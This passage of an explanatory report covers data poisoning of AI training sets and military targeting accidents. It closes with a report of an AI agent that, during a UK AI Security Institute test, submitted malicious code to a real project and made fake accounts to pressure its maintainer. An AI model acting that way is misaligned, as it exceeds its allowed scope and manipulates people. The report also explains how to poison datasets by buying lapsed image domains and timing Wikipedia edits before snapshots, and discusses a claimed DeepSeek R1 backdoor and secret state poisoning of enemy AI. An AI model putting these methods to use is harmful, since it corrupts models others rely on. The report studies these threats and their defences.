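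An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers rented six lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They excluded ordinary web crawlers by counting a computer only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's addresses that they controlled, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned "not found" for every picture requested.

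Researchers tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, at addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

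This work was a demonstration and did not change the published datasets. Hershkovitz lists "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" in 2023 among his real-world cases. If he means this work, as the date suggests, he has mistaken a demonstrated vulnerability for an attack.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets they studied. They searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. Among the larger domains in Conceptual Captions 3M they found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered pictures and found nothing malicious. The search could have missed an attacker who used a few small domains, or who broke into a website without buying its domain.

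### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many language models learn from it. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site, so they train on periodic snapshots. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the site within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article before they do, the malicious edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

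When Carlini and colleagues studied it, the English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article $i$:

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the current snapshot starts, which Wikimedia announces live, and the bracketed term is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. If the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached the article at 9.20, and the current one starts at 1.00, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at 10.20. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour.

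An edit made too late misses the Wikipedia snapshot, and one made too early gives volunteers time to remove it. About 32 per cent of the removals in the study took more than an hour. The researchers calculated that, with the best timing and one attempt per article, malicious edits would survive in at least 6.5 per cent of English articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. This matters for intelligence work because developers have less text to choose from in smaller languages and rely more on Wikipedia.

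All of this comes from records of past edits. Carlini and colleagues changed no articles, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to stop anyone from reaching 6.5 per cent. Even at that rate, an attacker would need to edit about 3,850 articles to place 250 documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the language-model experiments, and somebody would probably notice. The edits would all have to land in the same snapshot, because any that volunteers removed would be missing from the next one. An attacker who needed only a dozen false statements in little-read articles would have a much easier time.

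### Repairs to the two routes

A publisher can block the first route by adding a fingerprint of each original picture to the list, so that a developer's software can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six datasets now include such fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that checks them. That program made about three quarters of the requests their server received.

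Checking fingerprints can also reject harmless pictures, because a picture's fingerprint changes when, for example, a website resizes it. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A developer who kept only exact matches would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. Fingerprints, like signatures, also cannot reveal poison that was in the data from the start.

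The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5 per cent of them from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Volunteers remove 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. General crawls of the web are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to correct it.

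### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign interference online, exposed a group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that republished pro-Russian material across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. The paper puts the network's size at over 190 sites and its output in 2024 at more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day.

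The network publishes almost no original material. Its sites collect posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the sites appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". This aim is inferred from the sites' behaviour, but the inference is reasonable because publishing on this scale makes little sense if the intended readers are human.

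A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers. That figure became the most widely quoted on the subject. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its rules for scoring the answers. They also argued that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that its figure included answers that repeated a claim only to call it disinformation.

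In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, but about a third of them treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

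All 34 citations came in reply to very specific questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to questions the researchers had modelled on particular Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had used whatever the search returned on subjects about which reliable sources have published little, known as data voids, and had not been groomed.

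This result counts against the idea that volume alone has biased chatbots' answers on every subject. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a network publishes on obscure subjects because nobody else does, since that strategy would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also argues that Alyukov and colleagues' findings are compatible with NewsGuard's. The study asked only 13 different questions, 32 times each, so its sample is smaller than the number of responses suggests.

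Later audits seem to disagree widely. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream outlets had not covered them. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports second-hand that researchers for the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation separate from the Pravda network. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes by far the largest audit, which used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

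| Audit | Answers | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | – | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | A mix of broad and very specific false claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim; 52% rebutted it |
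| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | Claims that mainstream outlets had not covered | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions and from what counts as repeating a claim. In the Global Disinformation Index test, an answer that attributed a claim to the Russian defence ministry and added a warning still counted as repeating it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 per cent and Claude in 28 per cent. These are still high shares of all their answers, at roughly 34 per cent for Mistral and 20 per cent for Claude.

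One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not, although Russian state media reported in July 2026 that it had. Claude responded that the claim came from the Russian defence ministry and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and some of its answers presented the claim as fact while others stated that there was no evidence for it.

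Alyukov and colleagues write that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter such falsehoods because they seldom ask narrow questions about poorly covered subjects. Intelligence analysts ask such questions all the time, and a military user might well ask a model with access to open sources whether a particular village has changed hands. The low averages from the large audit are therefore less reassuring for a defence ministry than for the public.

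### Search or training

A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it through a search. The citation does not show that the page was in the model's training data or influenced its training. The Volnoye claim was only weeks old when the models repeated it, so they almost certainly found it through search too.

A researcher could isolate an effect on training by asking the same questions with search turned off and comparing models whose training data ended before and after the network began publishing in bulk. None of the audits above reports such a comparison, so an effect on training remains unproven, although there appears to have been an attempt. The network's pages have a proven effect on live-search answers to some narrow questions, which counts as retrieval poisoning if the network planted the pages to influence those answers.

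The distinction affects the remedy. The developers in *TildeOpen LLM* could drop the known sites before training, although the same stories appear on the state-media sites from which the network copies. Blocking sites in live search has had mixed results. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 out of 34), perhaps because other sites carried them too. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

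Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that some Russian campaigns pass a story through so many outlets that it eventually appears in ordinary search results. A chatbot may then repeat the story even though nobody aimed it at chatbots.

### Tay and DeepSeek R1

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Hershkovitz treats this as a case of poisoning through conversation, but some of the posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The nearest military equivalent would be a system that keeps learning while in use from data an enemy can supply, like the antivirus program in Lohn's example.

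A more recent case would be more important if it were confirmed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting advanced AI from tampering, state that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Pliny had put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's developers supposedly trained the model on it, which let users get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as proof that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild".

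Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence that the poisoning worked comes from the person who claims it did. Pliny quite plausibly planted the text, but the backdoor remains only a claim unless someone shows that the training data included the text and that the model responded to the trigger with web search turned off. Tests should also compare the trigger with similar phrases that Pliny had not planted, because people often get models to break their rules without any poisoning. Outsiders can run the web-search and comparison tests because DeepSeek has published R1's weights.

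### The missing military case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military or intelligence system. None of the four main cases in Hershkovitz's primer is military, although he wrote it for a defence audience and had good reason to include one. DARPA, as noted earlier, says that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. There were almost no known civilian cases in 2023 either. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the dataset study, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks".

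Secrecy could partly explain this. A ministry that found that its targeting software had been poisoned would not want to reveal the weakness, and the attacker would want to keep the method secret so as to use it again. Still, other secret sabotage has become public. Banerjee and Aarne mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems.

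Victims may also have failed to notice poisoning, given how poorly the TrojAI detectors worked on unfamiliar models. This explanation is hard to test because the evidence would look the same whether there had been no attacks or many.

The difficulty of poisoning a model probably explains more, at least for models that recognise vehicles. An outsider can buy a web address listed in LAION-400M, but the poisoned data must still affect the model after the military retrains it, and the attacker can rarely check whether it does. Covering a tank with a net or publishing a false web page for a chatbot to find is easier and gives quicker results.

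Attackers may also have had little to gain from poisoning until recently. Banerjee and Aarne concede in a footnote that states are unlikely to sabotage AI at its present level, partly because it is not yet central to developing weapons. They expect this to change once AI becomes central to weapons themselves. It is arguably close to that point now, since Maven helped US forces strike hundreds of targets a day in 2026.

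How much the silence means depends on how often an attack would become public. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance that somebody has poisoned a military system. If 10 per cent of such operations come to light, the absence of a confirmed case reduces that chance only to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8}\approx 18\ \text{per cent}.$$

If 80 per cent come to light, it falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, but the lower rate seems more likely for covert operations, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

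### States as poisoners

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. The poisoning could start in peacetime, before the enemy deploys the system.

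Conti thinks a recruited insider would work best, especially an engineer employed by the adversary, though this is also the riskiest method. An agent could also reach the data through a university, a contractor or a shared repository and corrupt it gradually. Even a suspected attack could help the attacker, because commanders who distrusted their software might go back to slower human analysis.

Conti says this route "is not hypothetical" but names no operation in which anyone has used it. Conti's evidence is that over 90 per cent of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there afterwards. That seems to count against the claim, since people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

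Conti considers several objections in the article. Other states could retaliate, and the United States is an easy target because its armed forces use open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. An adversary might also keep using a system it knew to be faulty. Conti answers that planners should choose strictly military targets and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Conti also argues that protecting American troops justifies some loss of worldwide trust in AI.

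The proposed safeguard requires more control than an attacker is likely to have. Someone who poisons training data usually cannot test the finished model, and cannot recall the data once others have copied it. A drone trained to ignore American armoured vehicles may classify something else as a target. Conti acknowledges a related uncertainty and suggests claiming only that poisoning may "statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". Poisoning that causes a small and unpredictable rise in errors is a poor weapon if some of those errors harm civilians.

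Besides misdirecting strikes, data poisoning could endanger civilians by corrupting data they use. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that military reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian use of data. Armed forces and civilians often rely on the same sources. A navy that filled public ship-tracking records with false positions to confuse an enemy's software could also mislead port authorities and rescue services. The number of possible targets is also growing. Bresnick and Probasco note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases.

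There is little public evidence that China or Russia plans to poison military systems. Conti writes that adversaries are actively developing both poisoning and defences against it, but identifies no programme or document. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario set in 2028 in which Chinese agents corrupt an American coding model and then attack banks and military networks. The Pravda network is better evidence of Russian interest in poisoning, although its known effects are on what chatbots tell the public. Greene and Shapiro are working with the research group Doublethink Lab to measure how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives during Taiwan's elections, but a high rate would not by itself show that anyone had planted those narratives.

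## Accident investigations

Accidents are better documented than data poisoning. Investigators have traced several military disasters step by step, from a console setting or an old database entry to the resulting deaths. Much of the equipment involved worked as its makers intended, which makes it harder to decide what failed. Theorists disagree about whether better management could have prevented such accidents.

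### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are connected. On an assembly line, a fault affects the next station and is easy to see. In a nuclear power station, many parts share pipes, power and sensors, so a fault in one can upset another that seems unrelated. In a tightly connected system, a failure spreads before people have time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely connected, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. Perrow argued that if a system is both complex and tightly connected, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and faster than the operators can understand.

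Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators believed it had closed and mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them a property of the system, not because they were frequent. He thought most accidents had simpler causes, such as a single broken part. He also doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma. Tight connections require strict central control, so that everyone reacts quickly and in the same way, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

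Two authors applied this theory to weapons in 2016. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* measured the danger of a failure by how much damage a weapon could do before a person regained control. The same reasoning applies to target lists. If software processes 1,000 targets a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for six hours could affect 250 of them. John Borrie, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argued that designers could not foresee every way autonomous weapons would fail, and that a human supervisor might not prevent an accident.

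Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These organisations train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and reward staff for reporting mistakes. On a carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. When a problem arises, authority passes to whoever knows most about it, then returns to the normal chain of command. This is how such organisations cope with Perrow's dilemma.

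Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some of them caused by the safeguards, in a history that had seemed to favour the optimists because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

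The optimistic and pessimistic views of accidents are both hard to disprove, because an optimist can find some good practice that the organisation neglected before any accident, and a pessimist can attribute any safe record to luck. Case studies are more useful for showing which safeguards failed and whether anyone in a similar position did better than for deciding between the two views.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

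On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks on shared displays and guides missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered.

| | What the crew believed | What Aegis recorded |
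|---|---|---|
| Height | About 7,800 feet and descending towards the ship | Above 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Identity signal | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | A civilian code only |
| Route | Suspicious | Inside a civilian air corridor |

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was then in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One sailor sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, but left the equipment aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away. The military code it picked up probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The crew also checked a list of civilian flights but did not find Flight 655. The ship broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

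The reports that the aircraft was descending came last. The large displays in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude on a small screen twice and compare the numbers. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew expected an attack and, in the report's words, probably engaged in "unconscious distortion of data" under stress. Better displays would have helped, and the investigation recommended looking at ways to show height on the large screens.

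In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway proposed a different explanation for the descent. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. When it merged its data with another ship's, it changed the number to 4131, and it later gave 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. If Rogers asked about 4474, the answer "descending" would have correctly described the wrong aircraft. This would make the disaster much more like the accidents Perrow described, since merging tracks and reusing numbers are sensible features and neither is dangerous by itself.

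The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had information about the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, which gives the optimists some support. But he was not in a gun battle and did not believe the aircraft was coming for his ship. His example shows that a crew could judge the aircraft correctly, though not that the crew of the Vincennes could have done so in the same few minutes.

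Rogers made the final decision, and Aegis did not choose the target. Central Command says its officers also make the final decisions when they use Maven. But Rogers relied on the information that reached him, so errors in it could lead him to make the wrong decision.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system had a larger part in choosing its targets. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April it hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile.

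The British board of inquiry traced the loss of the Tornado to several causes, including Patriot's broad rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The software classified aircraft and missiles by how they moved, and its rules covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The descending Tornado fitted those rules, so Patriot labelled it as a missile heading for the battery.

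Two other safeguards should have corrected the label. The Tornado's friend-identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the types of signal it could have used. The battery was also working alone, and much of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

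The second shooting depended more directly on automatic operation. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery's launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case they were needed, but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

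This is close to what Perrow described. Standby was a safeguard, and automatic mode made sense for a system that might face many missiles at once. The danger came from how the two interacted, which the officer who gave the order apparently did not consider.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that crews had too little information about their surroundings, and that the system's procedures were largely automatic. Crews had learned to trust the software. Patriot was set up for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. This mismatch between expected and actual conditions is a form of distribution shift, even though Patriot used written rules and did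 not learn from data.

The optimists' best evidence comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades. Tests had revealed the misclassification problem years before the war, but the army had neither fixed it nor trained crews properly to deal with it. The kind of organisation the Berkeley researchers admired would have treated those test results as a warning. The army could have foreseen misclassifications in general, though the particular combination of events on 2 April may have been hard to predict.

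### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, so explanations of the causes come largely from journalists reporting what officials told them.

The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September, says that new walls and entrances had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. A satellite picture from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) describes a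 satellite picture from 1 December 2025, shortly before the war, in which people stand in front of the walled-off building. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation reported by Air Force Times.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

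The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but that project is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Minab was therefore not the only out-of-date entry, and nobody outside the agency knows how many others exist.

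Officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings reported in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Gizmodo reported that investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information had passed between agencies, and that they were also looking at the agency that examines satellite images.

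Several checks could still have stopped the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal procedure for a fixed target. Analysts put it on a list long in advance, military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers see anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. The experts Albergotti interviewed did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

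After a series of mistaken strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon set up teams to help commanders plan strikes and check that targets were military. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had since cut these teams by 90 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Erfan reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and that no official responsible for civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

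The remaining staff had very little time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, after an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February. That rate is not the time planners spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and many targets were on old lists. But Erfan reports that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do.

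### The number of dead

Counts of the dead differ, partly because early counts came out while people were still identifying bodies. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated that figure in March. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with body bags and coffins, but did not confirm the total. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, gives at least 165.

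The later figures are lower and close together. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The remaining difference may come from who counts as a child at the school.

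### The unpublished report

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. Preliminary American findings, leaked by 11 March, attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Cooper also promised to publish the findings.

In July, Democratic senators gave the administration a week to release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported a problem with a separate intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed, while Crust News writes that nobody had ordered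 it and quotes an official as saying there had been "no detailed analysis". The review matters because it might establish why a record stayed wrong for years, whereas the investigation might establish who approved the coordinates.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Crust News' account of that story, the report had been nearly finished for months and blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI.

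The only detailed official findings in public therefore come from outside the US government. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, explains that the mission found the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and rejected the idea that one meant for the base had gone astray. But the crime it named was launching an indiscriminate attack, and its finding does not require that anyone knew the building was a school. It also concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the report was not credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, does not fully accept either position and argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

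### Was Minab an algorithmic accident?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who compile target lists. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and might have caught it, because software can read far more material than analysts can. A simple internet search would have found the school. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

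In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who named overreliance on AI as one of several causes of the strike. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

The March and September accounts address different questions, so they contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. In March the question was mainly whether a model had picked out the school, and no public evidence shows that one did. Albergotti writes that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound had probably been on a list for years. In September the question was whether people had relied on software to do checks it was not doing. They could have done so even if no model picked out the school.

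Some reports went well beyond their evidence. A French trade site's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, says that Pentagon investigators identified Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but the site's summary says that excessive use of Maven contributed to it. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Maven generated over 1,000 strike options on the first day and that its recommendations led to the bombing of the school. AI wrote that summary, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Neither report establishes that Maven recommended the school. Even if it did, it may have just passed on an entry from the official list.

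If somebody had corrected the database in 2019, the building would have come off the target list and the strike would not have happened, whatever software Central Command used. Without Maven, the database would still have been wrong, but the campaign would have been slower, so reviewers would have had more time and no reason to think that software was checking the records for them. They might have caught the error, but they had already missed it in several earlier reviews.

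*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan. One in 2015 hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. Another in 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children, after US forces misidentified them. Such mistakes can clearly happen without a system like Maven, but Maven may still have made a difference in 2026.

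The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is also uncertain. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that it would have worked at Minab. Many buildings on a real target list stand near a school or appear in some public directory, so a sensitive check would raise many alarms. Reviewers might not have had time to investigate each one on a day when US forces were striking a target every minute and a half.

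On the public evidence, Minab was an accident caused by stale data, and reliance on software probably removed one of the last chances to notice that the data was old. Only that reliance makes the accident algorithmic, and in a weaker sense, since no report identifies a model that gave a wrong output from correct information. A clearer answer would need Maven's records, which should show whether the software displayed the compound as a target, whether the entry carried a date, and whether anyone opened the pictures behind it. What the staff had been told about Maven's checks matters just as much. If their training said that Maven screened for old data, the fault lies largely with whoever wrote the training. If they assumed it did, this looks more like automation bias, which is better studied in experiments than in a single case.

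Perrow's theory only partly fits what happened. The strike campaign was tightly connected, because each step quickly followed the last and left little time to raise doubts. But the intelligence side failed because the tool holding the analyst's note wasn't connected to the one holding the target list. Connecting them would have made the system more complex but safer. The failure also didn't require a surprising combination of faults, since the database had well-known weaknesses that auditors had reported.

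The optimists' account fits better. Central Command had given up spare staff whose job was to question targets, a known defect had gone unrepaired for years, and a junior person who noticed the danger had no way to stop the process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. If so, even a better-run command would have needed years to rebuild those skills, and its commander could not have done it in the last week of February.

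### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026 an AI agent caused a different kind of accident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October the institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said it had caused no harm.

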